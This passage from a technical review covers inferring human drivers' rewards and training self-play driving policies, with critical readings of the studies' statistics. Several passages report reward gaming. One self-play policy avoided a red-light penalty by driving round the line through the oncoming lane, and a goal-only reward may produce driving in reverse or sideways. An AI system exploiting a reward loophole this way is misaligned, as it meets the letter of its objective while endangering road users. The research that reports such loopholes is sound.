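Other road users react realistically in a road test, which no simulator can guarantee. But they can also hide the planner's weaknesses, because the driver behind will usually leave more room if the car hesitates or brakes without good reason. The safety driver also hides weaknesses by preventing crashes that would otherwise count against the planner. Even if nobody had intervened, 268 miles without a crash would only show, with 95% confidence, that the crash rate is below about one per 90 miles. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite earlier work which found that road testing alone can't feasibly provide statistically convincing evidence of safety.

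The road tests also had only one learned driver at a time. Konstantinidis and colleagues had copies of a learned policy control all the traffic, but only in simulation and for ten seconds. Some faults appear only when many copies drive together. If a planner brakes 10% harder than the car in front of it, one such car among human drivers would attract little attention. But in a line of ten, the last car would brake about 2.4 times as hard as the first, so gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared at the front would become hard braking at 4.7 at the back.

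Two cars running TreeIRL would also each plan as if the other's path were fixed. At a narrow point in the road, both might wait, or both might go. Researchers could test for both problems without risk to the public by running a few self-driving cars on a closed track, first in a line and then meeting at a narrowed lane.

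## Observational studies: what fitted objectives say about human drivers

Some researchers fit rewards to learn about human drivers. They choose a few features, such as speed, comfort and the distance to the car ahead, fit the weights to recorded traffic, and interpret each weight as a preference. A planner such as DriveIRL has a different purpose. Its reward has to make it drive well, but the weights don't have to describe real drivers' preferences.

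### One reward per driver on a Californian motorway

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) fitted a separate reward to each of 100 drivers on US Highway 101. The recordings come from NGSIM, the motorway dataset also used for PS-GAIL, and cover 640 metres of road between 7:50 and 8:05 am. Each car takes 50 to 70 seconds to drive through, which is much longer than a nine-second Waymo window and long enough to fit a reward to one person. Half of the drivers changed lanes.

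The model assumes that a driver imagines a few plans for the next five seconds, anticipates what each would lead to, and picks one by the maximum-entropy rule. The candidate plans combine 11 target speeds, from 5 metres per second below the current speed to 5 above it, with up to three lanes. They are smooth curves, and real driving is too jittery to match any of them. Huang, Wu and Lv therefore replaced each recorded trajectory with a smooth curve that has the same start and end. The reward has seven learned weights on four kinds of feature:

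- *Speed*: the car's speed.
- *Comfort*: the size of the forward acceleration, the sideways acceleration and the forward jerk, each with its own weight.
- *Risk*: exp(−h) for the car ahead and again for the car behind, where h is the time in seconds that the following car needs to cover the gap. The risk is 0.14 at two seconds and 0.37 at one.
- *Interaction*: the total braking that the plan forces on other cars.

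To calculate the interaction feature, the simulation moves the other cars along their recorded paths until one gets too close to the car ahead. That car then brakes according to a standard car-following formula. An eighth feature, collisions, has a fixed weight of −10 because fixing it gave more accurate predictions than learning it. Like the offset in the AIRL experiments, this weight comes from the designers and doesn't measure how much drivers fear a crash.

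Huang, Wu and Lv conclude that most drivers care about avoiding risk both ahead and behind, while the weights on speed, comfort and interaction differ from person to person. They support this with a few examples. In one, a driver comes up behind a slower car. Staying in the lane at the same speed would shorten the gap and raise the risk ahead. Moving left would force a car in that lane to brake, and this driver's reward has a large weight on interaction. Moving right would reduce comfort somewhat, but the driver's weight on speed is larger than the weights on comfort. The model gives moving right a probability of nearly 75%, and the driver did move right. Another driver could have gone faster in the left lane but has large weights on comfort, and the model gives staying in the current lane a probability of 88%.

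These explanations are plausible, but the model's features limit what it can find, and none of them represents the driver's destination. This stretch of road has an exit, and a driver heading for it might also move right, regardless of what they thought of the slow car.

### How well the personal rewards predict

Huang, Wu and Lv tested the rewards by taking the three most probable plans in each test window and measuring how far the closest one ended from the driver's real position five seconds later.

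| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| One reward per driver | 2.07 m |
| One reward for all drivers | 2.68 m |
| Standard car-following and lane-change formulas | 4.50 m |
| Constant speed | 4.99 m |

The table exaggerates the benefit of IRL over simple formulas because the learned rewards had three predictions, while the last two models had one each. This doesn't affect the comparison between personal and shared rewards, which has other problems.

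Each driver's data consist of 50 five-second windows cut from a drive of 50 to 70 seconds, so the windows must start about one second apart and overlap heavily. Huang, Wu and Lv randomly chose 35 windows for training and 15 for testing, so nearly every test window contains driving that was also in the training data. The shared reward came from 150 windows of 20 drivers, so at least 80 of the 100 test drivers were new to it. A personal reward could have predicted better even if all drivers had the same preferences, because it could adapt to anything peculiar about that driver's minute of traffic. Despite the overlap, the error of the personal rewards was 31% higher in testing than in training, compared with 20% for the shared reward.

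The simulation also used the recorded paths of the surrounding cars, which the driver could not have known in advance. When Huang, Wu and Lv replaced these paths with forecasts, the error rose to 2.32 metres for the personal rewards and 2.72 for the shared one, and the advantage of the personal rewards shrank by a third. Drivers very probably differ, but to measure convincingly how much, researchers would need to observe the same people on a different day or road.

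### Features that were left out

Removing the interaction feature increased the test error from 2.07 to 2.20 metres for personal rewards and from 2.68 to 3.41 metres for the shared one. Perhaps the other weights in a personal reward can compensate for the missing feature more easily than those in a shared reward. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) reports a similar result for 153 lane changes on another Californian motorway, Interstate 80. A reward fitted to 100 of them reproduced human driving in the other 53 better when it included a courtesy feature.

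Both results suggest that drivers take the cars behind them into account, though the motive could be courtesy or self-protection. A plan that leaves little room behind makes the following driver brake and also increases the chance of being hit. If a model has a feature for the risk from behind but none for interaction, courteous driving will be modeled as self-protection. If it has both, the weight has to be divided between two features that usually rise and fall together.

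In the same experiments, log replay, in which the other cars always follow their recorded paths, made both kinds of reward fit the training data slightly better but predict the test data worse. The shared reward's test error rose from 2.68 to 3.17 metres. Huang, Wu and Lv suspect this happened because the replayed cars did not make room.

Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig, in *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, tested whether drivers keep away from erratic cars. They ran an existing prediction network on the traffic and measured its error for each nearby car over the last 0.2 seconds. They then added two features that penalized closeness to a car more when the network had mispredicted it. On 163 test lane changes, these features reduced the average distance from the human trajectories by 5.9%. The improvement was 8% to 14% on US-101 but only 1% to 4% on Interstate 80. It is unclear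 what the drivers were reacting to, because the network's errors may grow when a car brakes suddenly or its track is noisy. The features could therefore partly reflect braking, or data faults that no driver saw.

### How far each driver thinks ahead

A recording of a merge doesn't show what the drivers expected of each other, so the researcher has to assume it. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, tested how much the recovered reward weights depend on that assumption. They used 45 two-car encounters at a forced merge in the INTERACTION dataset, 30 for training and 15 for testing, and a reward with features for progress, comfort and safety.

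Their model gives each driver a *level* of reasoning. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects. A level-1 driver assumes others are at level 0 and chooses accordingly, a level-2 driver assumes they are at level 1, and so on. At each level, the driver picks an action by the maximum-entropy rule.

In the go-or-wait game from the theory of several equilibria, a driver's choice depends heavily on their level of reasoning. The payoffs are 2 for going first, 1 for letting the other driver go, 0 if both wait and −10 for a crash. A level-0 driver expects the other car to stay where it is, so going is worth 2 and waiting 0, and the driver goes with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. A level-1 driver expects the other to go 88% of the time, so going is worth 0.88 × (−10) + 0.12 × 2 ≈ −8.6, while waiting is worth 0.88.

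| Level | Expectation about the other driver | Probability of going |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays where they are | 88% |
| 1 | Goes 88% of the time | Less than 0.01% |
| 2 | Almost always waits | 88% |

All three drivers have the same reward. But an analyst who assumes that everybody is at level 1 has to assign an unusual reward, such as a very small penalty for crashing, to any driver who goes.

Tian and colleagues estimated the levels and weights together. They compared this with a method that puts every driver at level 1, and with a leader-follower method in which each driver responds to the other's recorded path as if they knew it beforehand. They fitted each model 15 times from random starting weights.

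| Assumption | Merging driver cares most about | Driver in the main lane cares most about | Correct yielding decisions | Average distance from real trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels estimated from the data | Progress, comfort and safety in balance | Progress and comfort | 93% | 10.86 |
| Everyone at level 1 | Safety and comfort | Safety and comfort | 73% | 17.38 |
| Leader and follower fixed | Safety and comfort | Safety in some runs, progress in others | 60% | 24.02 |

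Depending on the assumption, drivers in the main lane appear either to leave safety to the merging car or to care about it a great deal. Under the leader-follower assumption, the same data led to both conclusions, depending only on a run's random starting weights. Tian and colleagues attribute the two clusters to the fixed roles, which don't suit every recorded encounter. They list *Courteous Autonomous Cars* among the methods that fix the roles in advance, so its estimate of courtesy may also depend on that assumption.

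The model with estimated levels reproduced the test encounters best, including one in which both drivers accelerated before the driver in the main lane eased off. When all drivers were modeled at level 1, both simulated cars hesitated until the end of the lane forced one of them to merge, as the table for the game would predict. But with 15 test encounters, 93% and 73% probably mean 14 and 11 correct decisions, and a difference of three could easily be due to chance. Good predictions also support only the combination of weights and levels, not either one separately. Tian and colleagues find it intuitive that drivers with right of way leave safety to others, but nobody knows the true weights.

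Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that a model is correct. In a model like that of Huang, Wu and Lv, with fixed candidates and a weighted sum of features, the likelihood has a single peak, so every run ends at the same weights even if the model is wrong. Tian and colleagues' approach would be hard to extend to dense traffic. They divided positions and speeds into coarse steps, but two cars on two lanes still had 250,000 joint states.

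### Several rewards in place of one

A single reward fitted to many drivers is an average over the recordings, as Wu and colleagues say of the one they fitted. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) fitted several rewards instead in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*. They used 270 trajectories from two roundabouts, one in Germany and one in the United States, and chose cars that interacted little with other traffic. The features were acceleration, jerk and the difference between the car's speed and a speed suited to the bend.

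One version of the method sorted the 210 training trajectories into three clusters with similar features and fitted a reward to each cluster. The other fitted a reward to every trajectory. To predict a new driver's trajectory, it found the recorded trajectories most similar to the driver's recent driving and averaged their rewards, giving more weight to the closest matches. On the 60 test trajectories, the average error was 9.91 metres with a single reward, 8.67 with three rewards, and 6.46 with the average reward of the 19 most similar trajectories.

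In a simulated test without measurement noise, Sun and colleagues got the best predictions using only the nearest trajectory, and adding more made the predictions worse. With human recordings, the predictions improved as they averaged more rewards, which they attribute to noisy and sparse data. A reward fitted to one recorded trajectory therefore contains a good deal of error, so two drivers with different fitted weights may have the same preferences.

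Sun and colleagues also showed ten students videos of driving generated from the three cluster rewards and asked what the driver seemed to want. The answers matched the fitted weights well, which suggests that people can recognise what the weights mean from the driving they produce. It doesn't show that the recorded drivers had those preferences, because the videos were generated from the rewards. Traffic recordings also show most drivers only once, so a cluster may equally represent a type of person or people who were running late.

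Recording one person over repeated drives can help separate a lasting style from a passing mood. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021) recorded repeated drives by human participants in a simulator and fitted a distribution of cost functions to each driver. These distributions reproduced the participants' driving better than one fixed cost function per driver. If a person's cost weights vary between situations, comparing two people from one minute of driving each can be misleading.

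### People following automated cars

In *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, Wen, Jian and He studied whether people drive differently behind an automated car. From Waymo's recordings, they extracted 264 cases of a human driver following a Waymo car and 1,376 of one following another human driver. Each case lasts at least 15 seconds and takes place on a straight road without lane changes. They then classified the drivers in each group as aggressive or non-aggressive and excluded those who fitted neither type.

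Before inferring any rewards, Wen and colleagues fitted the standard car-following formula to each case and compared its five parameters. The preferred time gap and the maximum acceleration differed significantly between the two groups for both types of driver. But they ran ten tests, one for each parameter and driver type. A strict correction requires a p-value below 0.005, and only the difference in preferred time gap among aggressive drivers meets that threshold (p = 0.003).

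The average time gaps also show how much the result depends on the sorting.

| Type of driver | Behind a Waymo car | Behind a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Non-aggressive | 2.75 s (89 drivers) | 2.69 s (892 drivers) |
| Aggressive | 2.24 s (112 drivers) | 1.98 s (358 drivers) |
| Both types, weighted by number | 2.46 s | 2.48 s |

Both types left a longer gap behind a Waymo car, but the overall averages are nearly the same because 56% of the drivers behind a Waymo car ended up in the aggressive group, compared with 29% of the others. Wen and colleagues sorted the two sets of drivers separately, so "aggressive" may not mean the same thing in both. The figures are compatible with people keeping further away from automated cars, but also with no difference in the average gap.

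Even a real difference might have other causes. Drivers may respond to the way a Waymo car accelerates and brakes, whether or not they notice that it is automated. Since Waymo's recordings don't distinguish manual from autonomous driving, some of the cars the study treats as automated may also have been driven by a person.

Wen and colleagues inferred rewards with IQ-Learn, which fits a neural estimate of each action's long-term value and calculates the reward from it. They report that drivers have different preferences when following automated cars than when following human drivers. For example, non-aggressive drivers at 12 to 16 metres per second seem to prefer going slightly slower than the automated car ahead. IQ-Learn also predicted the gaps more accurately than GAIL, AIRL and the car-following formula. However, Wen and colleagues kept the version of each learned model that did best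 on the test data, and each type of driver had only about 20 test cases, so the reported errors are probably too low.

The rewards of the two types of driver are also hard to compare. Wen and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.975 for non-aggressive drivers and 0.99 for aggressive ones because those values worked best. At ten steps a second, these correspond to planning about 4 and 10 seconds ahead. The recovered reward depends on the discount factor, so two drivers who behaved identically could get different rewards.

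### Driving cultures

*Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces a method for adapting an automated car to a new country. It splits human driving into a *driving archetype*, which is the same everywhere, and a *driving culture*, which differs between countries. The method learns both parts in one country, reuses the archetype in another, and estimates only the culture from local recordings. The tests used motorway datasets from Germany, China and the United States, with 44,475, 6,541 and 5,068 kilometres of test driving respectively. In the best case, the method needed 1.33% of the local data previously required.

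This is good evidence that a model from one country needs only a small correction in another, at least on motorways. It is weaker evidence that the correction measures culture. The three datasets probably also differ in speed limits, congestion, road design and the share of lorries, and with only one dataset per country, we can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of culture. In Samavi and colleagues' results, for example, the unpredictability features helped much more on US-101 than on Interstate 80, though both are in California, and the improvement on the German data (6%, from only eight test lane changes) was in between. An analyst who had only the US-101 and German data might have concluded that Americans are warier of erratic drivers than Germans are.

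Recordings from several roads in each country would allow a fairer test. If the fitted weights for two German motorways are closer to each other than to the weights for a Chinese motorway with similar traffic, culture becomes a more convincing explanation.

### How to read a weight

A weight can be interpreted only together with the units of its feature. Huang, Wu and Lv sum each feature over the five seconds of a plan and divide by the largest value in the dataset, so all features run from 0 to 1. They then highlight the three features with the largest weights as the most important to a driver. But a feature's influence on a choice is its weight multiplied by how much the feature varies among the candidate plans. If the weight on speed is 2 and the candidates' scaled speeds range from 0.6 to 0.8, speed changes the reward by at most 0.4. If the weight on jerk is −3 but nearly all candidates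 have a scaled jerk between 0 and 0.1, jerk changes the reward by at most 0.3 among those plans. Speed then matters more, even though its weight is smaller in magnitude.

Dividing by the maximum also makes the weights depend on outliers. If one noisy track doubles the largest jerk in the dataset, every other driver's scaled jerk halves, and their weights on jerk have to double to explain the same driving.

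Trade-offs are easier to compare in physical units. Suppose average speed is divided by its maximum of 20 metres per second and given a weight of 4, while average acceleration is divided by its maximum of 3 metres per second squared and given a weight of −1.2. Each metre per second of speed then adds 4/20 = 0.2 to the reward, and each metre per second squared of acceleration lowers it by 1.2/3 = 0.4. The driver would therefore give up 2 metres per second of average speed to avoid 1 metre per second squared of average acceleration. This ratio also doesn't depend on the overall scale of the reward, which can't be separated in the data from how erratic the driver is.

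Some weights can't be separated even with perfect measurements. In Huang, Wu and Lv's candidates, a car that starts without accelerating and changes its speed by Δv over T seconds follows the curve

v(t) = v₀ + Δv(3s² − 2s³), with s = t/T.

Over the whole plan, the size of the acceleration adds up to |Δv| and the size of the jerk to 3|Δv|/T, or 0.6|Δv| for a five-second plan. The two features are proportional, so dividing each by its maximum would make them identical if every plan started with zero acceleration. They differ only in plans that begin while the car is already speeding up or slowing down. Huang, Wu and Lv penalise squared weights, which splits the preference evenly between identical features. A driver with a true weight of −4 on jerk and 0 on acceleration would then be assigned −2 on each. Wu and colleagues penalise the absolute size of the weights instead, which tends to leave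 the whole weight on one of two similar features. The choice of penalty can therefore determine whether a driver appears to dislike acceleration, jerk or both.

Features with the same name can also measure different things.

| Study | Speed feature |
|---|---|
| Huang, Wu and Lv | Speed itself |
| Wu and colleagues | Squared difference from the speed limit |
| Sun and colleagues | Squared difference from a speed suited to the bend |
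| Samavi and colleagues | Squared difference from the average speed of the four nearest cars |

Suppose a car is travelling at 28 metres per second on a road with a limit of 30, among cars that average 25. If the model rewards speed itself, the driver would accelerate without limit. If it rewards staying close to the speed limit, the driver would accelerate to 30, and if it rewards staying close to the average speed of traffic, the driver would slow down. A larger weight on speed can therefore mean that a driver is in a hurry in one study and that a driver keeps pace with traffic in another.

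Predictions depend less on modelling choices than the fitted weights do. In Huang and colleagues' 2022 planner, learned weights produced more human-like plans than weights tuned by an expert, and replacing maximum-entropy IRL with maximum-margin IRL, an older method, made little difference to the plans. Across different models and roads, predictions also improve when the model allows for differences between drivers or drives, and when it includes the effect of a plan on other cars. The ranking of one driver's preferences depends much more on the scaling, the penalty and the assumed reasoning of the other drivers. Claims about fear, courtesy or culture require further interpretation, which the predictions hardly test.

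Huang, Wu and Lv also point out that their reward only ranks a short list of sensible plans, and that its use as an ordinary reward for reinforcement learning needs further study. A policy trained on it could find behaviour that was never on the list. For example, if the reward has a positive weight on speed and no feature for the speed limit, the policy might drive too fast on an empty road.

### Looking inside neural rewards

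A weighted sum of seven features can't represent a driver who likes speed on an open road but not behind a lorry, unless one of the features captures that combination. A neural reward can learn such combinations from thousands of scenes, but it has no single weight to interpret. Rosbach's doctoral thesis describes a compromise in which a network predicts a separate reward function for each driving situation. The reward can adapt to the scene, but it no longer describes a fixed driver preference.

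Wen and colleagues examined their neural reward in slices, varying two inputs at a time and holding the others at their average. They warn that the preferences a slice shows may change when the other inputs change. A car-following state has only three inputs (speed, gap and relative speed), so three slices cover every pair. The policy that Cornelisse and colleagues trained in PufferDrive takes 1,124 numbers as input. A reward network with the same inputs would have about 630,000 slices, and most would be meaningless because they would hold inputs such as the road edge's position at an average over thousands of scenes, which doesn't describe an actual road.

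The checks on larger networks described earlier were mostly of individual cases, such as the gated road in Nottingham. Such checks can expose mistakes, but they don't provide a trade-off to compare with a fitted weight.

A researcher could come closer by editing real scenes, taking a thousand recorded merges, moving the car behind one metre closer in each, and recording how much the reward changes. Changing the merging car's speed in the same scenes would give an estimate of how much speed a metre of space is worth. The researcher should then repeat the measurement on several networks trained on the same recordings from different random starts. If the estimates differ, the trade-off comes from the training run and can't be attributed to the drivers.

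## Comparison experiments: policies trained without inferring an objective

A reward for a simulated driver can be as simple as one point for arriving and minus one for crashing. If simulation takes little compute, reinforcement learning with this reward may already produce good drivers, and inferring what human drivers want is worthwhile only if it improves on this.

Most of this work uses *self-play*, in which all the simulated cars run copies of the same policy. The other cars improve along with the policy, so the training scenes get harder without anyone designing a curriculum. However, a reward with only a few terms leaves much of the driving behavior unspecified. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that a policy rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may learn to get there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

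### Gigaflow: self-play without human data

The best-known example is Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues introduced in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). A single policy controls the cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and it learns without recordings of people. Two later papers on self-play, *SHRED* (2026) and *TerraZero* (2026), note that all these road users follow the same equations of motion, and *TerraZero* also mentions that the maps are synthetic. Training took ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026).

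Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in Gigaflow's reward. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a similar reward. A car gains reward for reaching waypoints, moving forward, and staying centred and aligned in its lane. It loses reward for colliding, leaving the road, running red lights, and accelerating or braking harder than 3 metres per second squared. The penalty for hitting another vehicle is C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the car's speed in metres per second, so it is three times as large at 20 metres per second as at a standstill.

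At the start of a run, each car draws its own C at random between 0 and 1, along with most of its other reward weights. The policy receives these weights as inputs, a technique called *reward conditioning*. A single network learns to drive carefully when C is high and recklessly when it is low, so the training traffic contains both kinds of driver. After training, the designer picks a driving style by fixing the weights.

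According to Sisask and colleagues, Gigaflow's cars drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). For human drivers, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* gives one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. This comparison favours Gigaflow because its cars met only copies of themselves in the test.

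Gigaflow also did well in other traffic. On the test routes of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, it scored 93 out of 100. In Waymo scenes where the other cars followed the standard car-following formula, it scored 99.16% on its developers' own combined measure, while the recorded human drivers could score at most 99.07%. Its cars drove safely but not much like those drivers. They got 46% further along their routes and were on average 5.9 metres from the recorded positions.

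### Which traffic rules appear without human data

Sisask and colleagues followed Gigaflow's approach in PufferDrive, using a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to deploy a real car. Their two policies trained for eight to ten days each on one data-centre GPU and scored only 29 and 30 on the CARLA routes. Gigaflow's results may still be reproducible, because the Tartu networks are a tenth of the size and had not trained on CARLA's maps, and Sisask and colleagues deliberately left out any penalty at stop signs.

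The Tartu experiment is more useful as evidence about traffic rules. Sisask and colleagues built test scenes and observed how the better of the two driving policies behaved in them.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 128 turns that begin in the wrong lane | The car changed lanes before turning in 127, but only 1 to 3 seconds ahead for left turns |
| 63 meetings between a car on a main road and one on a side road | No collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% |
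| 64 pedestrians waiting at a crossing | The car stopped for 39% |
| 64 pedestrians already crossing | The car stopped for 14%, passed behind 71% and drove in front of 15% |

Turning from the correct lane helps a car reach its next waypoint without a crash, so the reward encourages it indirectly. Which car gives way at a side road is a matter of convention, because either order avoids a crash, as in the go-or-wait game. This policy learned an order that an Estonian driver would not expect. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one of the 63 scenes.

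The policy also found a loophole in the reward. The simulator draws a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction and deducts reward when a car crosses it. In 16% of the red-light violations that the researchers examined in CARLA, the car went round the line through the oncoming lane. (Most of the others happened because CARLA and the training simulator define a violation differently.)

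A designer can close this loophole with another penalty. Yielding is harder to handle this way, because Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general rule for deciding whether a car has yielded at a stop line. But recordings of human drivers contain many examples of yielding, and a policy can learn from those without a definition.

### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues kept the reward short and used human recordings to fill in the rest. A car gets +1 for coming within two metres of its goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Training has two stages:

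1. Train a network by behavioural cloning on a small set of human recordings, then freeze it. This network is the *anchor*.
2. Train a new policy by self-play for 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, with a penalty for action probabilities that differ from the anchor's.

The penalty uses the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty applies in the situations the policy reaches in the simulator, which may differ greatly from the recorded ones.

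Half an hour of data consists of 200 nine-second recordings. When an anchor trained on so little data controls all the cars, only 28% of them reach their goals without colliding or leaving the road. The policy trained using this anchor succeeds in 97% of cases.

In the main test, the policy drove one car among log-replay traffic in 10,000 scenes that were not in the training data. Some collisions are unavoidable in such a test, so the researchers counted a collision as the policy's fault only if the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving towards it. They compared self-play with SMART, the imitation model that DecompGAIL also builds on.

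| Method | Human driving used | Collisions when the policy drives all cars | At-fault collisions with replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| SMART | 52 days | 6.1% | 1.6% |

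The anchor also made collisions less severe. The car's speed changed by more than 15 miles per hour in 23.3% of collisions without an anchor and 2.0% with one. This is probably partly because cars without an anchor drove faster, finishing in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for anchored cars. With a discount factor of 0.99, arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.68 and arriving after 64 is worth 0.53, so the reward by itself encourages cars to rush.

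### How much the half hour explains

The differences between 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours are too small to interpret. Cornelisse and colleagues report margins of ±0.2 to ±0.5 percentage points for the self-play rates, but they don't explain what the margins represent, and they list only one random seed. The table shows their best policies, so a typical training run may do worse. An appendix gives an at-fault rate of 0.5% to 1% for self-play alone, which seems to contradict the 2.1% in the table. The lower figure may refer to runs in which the policy drives all the cars, since the appendix also reports a 1.5-point gap between that setting and human replay.

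Log replay also favours the anchored policy, which can avoid collisions by following the human path without reacting to other road users. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested against cars that react according to the standard car-following formula, in the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths.

| Human driving used | At fault, replayed humans | At fault, reactive cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
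| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 52 days (SMART) | 2.7% | Not tested |

The anchor's advantage is smaller against reactive cars, and it almost disappears with three hours of data. SMART did much worse than the anchored policies in the random scenes but does about as well as them here, although the paper states that their lead over SMART stays the same.

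The data are also fairly uniform. All the demonstrations come from Waymo's own cars, and the test scenes come from the same dataset. Half an hour of data may be enough to learn how these drivers behave but not to cover the variety among ordinary motorists. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent data efficiency could reflect this uniformity.

The half-hour figure also excludes other data taken from the logs. Self-play used the maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, which together last about 125 hours. The recorded destinations themselves contain some information about how people drove. With only ten of these scenes and the same half hour of demonstrations, the at-fault rate was 14%.

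### How a KL penalty relates to a reward

Penalising a policy for departing from an anchor can amount to giving it an extra reward. Write τ(a) for the anchor's probability of an action in some situation and π(a) for the policy's. The divergence from policy to anchor is

D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)].

If the reward for each action is r(a) and the penalty has strength λ, the policy maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − λD(π‖τ) = Σ π(a)[r(a) + λ log τ(a)] + λH(π),

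where H(π) is the policy's entropy. This is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with λ log τ(a) added to the reward, so actions that the anchor considers likely earn more. The best policy for a single decision is proportional to τ(a) exp(r(a)/λ).

If r is zero, the best policy is the anchor itself, so log τ is a reward that explains the anchor's behaviour. In this sense, an anchored policy already uses a crude inferred objective. Fu and colleagues found the same kind of reward in the simplest version of AIRL, where it depended on the roads and vehicles used in training.

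Cornelisse and colleagues use the opposite direction, D(τ‖π) = Σ τ(a) log[τ(a)/π(a)]. Since the anchor is fixed, reducing this divergence is equivalent to reducing −Σ τ(a) log π(a), the ordinary cloning loss with the anchor's action probabilities in place of recorded actions. This makes the method close to DAgger with a cloned network as the expert. The anchor can provide action probabilities in situations that no recorded driver was in, though they may be poor there.

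In a one-step example with invented numbers, a driver can wait or push in. Pushing in earns 1 more than waiting, and λ is 0.1.

| Anchor's probability of pushing in | Policy's probability with D(π‖τ) | Policy's probability with D(τ‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.96% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 90% |
| 0.0001% | 2% | 90% |

When the anchor almost never pushes in, a policy trained with the D(π‖τ) penalty almost stops doing so too. With D(τ‖π), the policy still pushes in 90% of the time, because this penalty mainly keeps it from dropping what the anchor often does. A policy trained with D(τ‖π) may therefore keep a manoeuvre that is absent from the human data if it earns enough reward.

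### SPACeR, fine-tuning and the realism score

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used D(π‖τ), with a large imitation model as the anchor. The anchor takes the whole scene as input, while the policy is a small network that takes in only its surroundings. After 1 billion steps of self-play in GPUDrive, the policy scored 0.741 for realism, compared with 0.710 for self-play alone and 0.766 for the anchor. It also simulated nearly ten times as many scenes per second as the imitation models.

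Even here, the penalty is exactly equivalent to a reward only for a single decision. Chang and colleagues add it to the training loss in each situation the policy reaches, but don't count it in the car's future reward. The policy therefore learns to act like the anchor in its current situation, but the penalty doesn't encourage it to avoid later situations where acting like the anchor would be difficult.

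They also tried log τ directly as a reward. Combined with a reward for reaching the goal, it gave a realism score of 0.69, whereas the KL penalty gave 0.73. The difference may come from the entropy term in the formula above, which the log-probability reward lacks. Suppose 60% of human drivers go straight at a junction and 40% turn. With log τ alone, a policy maximizes its reward by always going straight, so its traffic loses the variety of human driving. With the KL penalty, the reward for reaching the goal was unnecessary, and removing it slightly improved realism.

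The anchor in SPACeR came from *closed-loop supervised fine-tuning*, which uses no reward. A cloned model drives in the simulator, then trains to stay close to the log from whatever position it reaches. In Chang and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuned model had a realism score of 0.766 and collided in 6% of cases, compared with 0.720 and 17% for a version of SMART. But fine-tuning seems to need a lot of data. When Cornelisse and colleagues fine-tuned SMART models that had learned from 30 minutes of driving, at-fault collisions rose from 12.5% to 18.3%. With 30 hours of driving, they still rose slightly, from 3.3% to 4.0%.

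RLFTSim instead uses the realism score itself as the reward, and performs about as well as DecompGAIL. Chang and colleagues give reasons for caution about this score. In one of their scenes, the logged car turns into a car park, and the simulated car gets a low map score for legally driving straight on along the road. If noise in the log makes a recorded car appear to hit something, a simulation that repeats the error scores higher. A policy trained on the score would also learn from these mistakes.

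### Driving among unfamiliar cars

A self-play policy is trained only with copies of itself, so it may depend on how those copies drive. Distelzweig and colleagues tested this in 1,000 Waymo scenes chosen for their interactions, using eight kinds of surrounding traffic. A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise, it scores up to 100 based on comfort and lane keeping. The table shows results for four of the eight kinds of traffic.

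| Planner | Self-play cars | Car-following formula | SMART cars | Replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 38.8 |
| SMART | 33.3 | 27.7 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| Rule-based planner | 29.1 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 20.6 |
| Rules, with self-play as backup | 59.4 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 41.7 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training partners. The scores alone are weak evidence for this, because self-play cars may simply be easier to drive among. The self-play policy scores 35% lower among replayed humans than among self-play cars, but the rule-based planner, which had no training partners, also scores 29% lower.

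The collision rates are more convincing. Over 100 billion training steps, a self-play policy caused almost no collisions among its own copies. Among cars that used the car-following formula, its collision rate was about ten times higher and didn't improve steadily with training. Adding reward terms for comfort and lane keeping widened the gap. Cornelisse and colleagues found the reverse pattern in policies trained only against replayed humans, which caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of cases among replayed humans but in 0.8% to 1.2% among their own copies.

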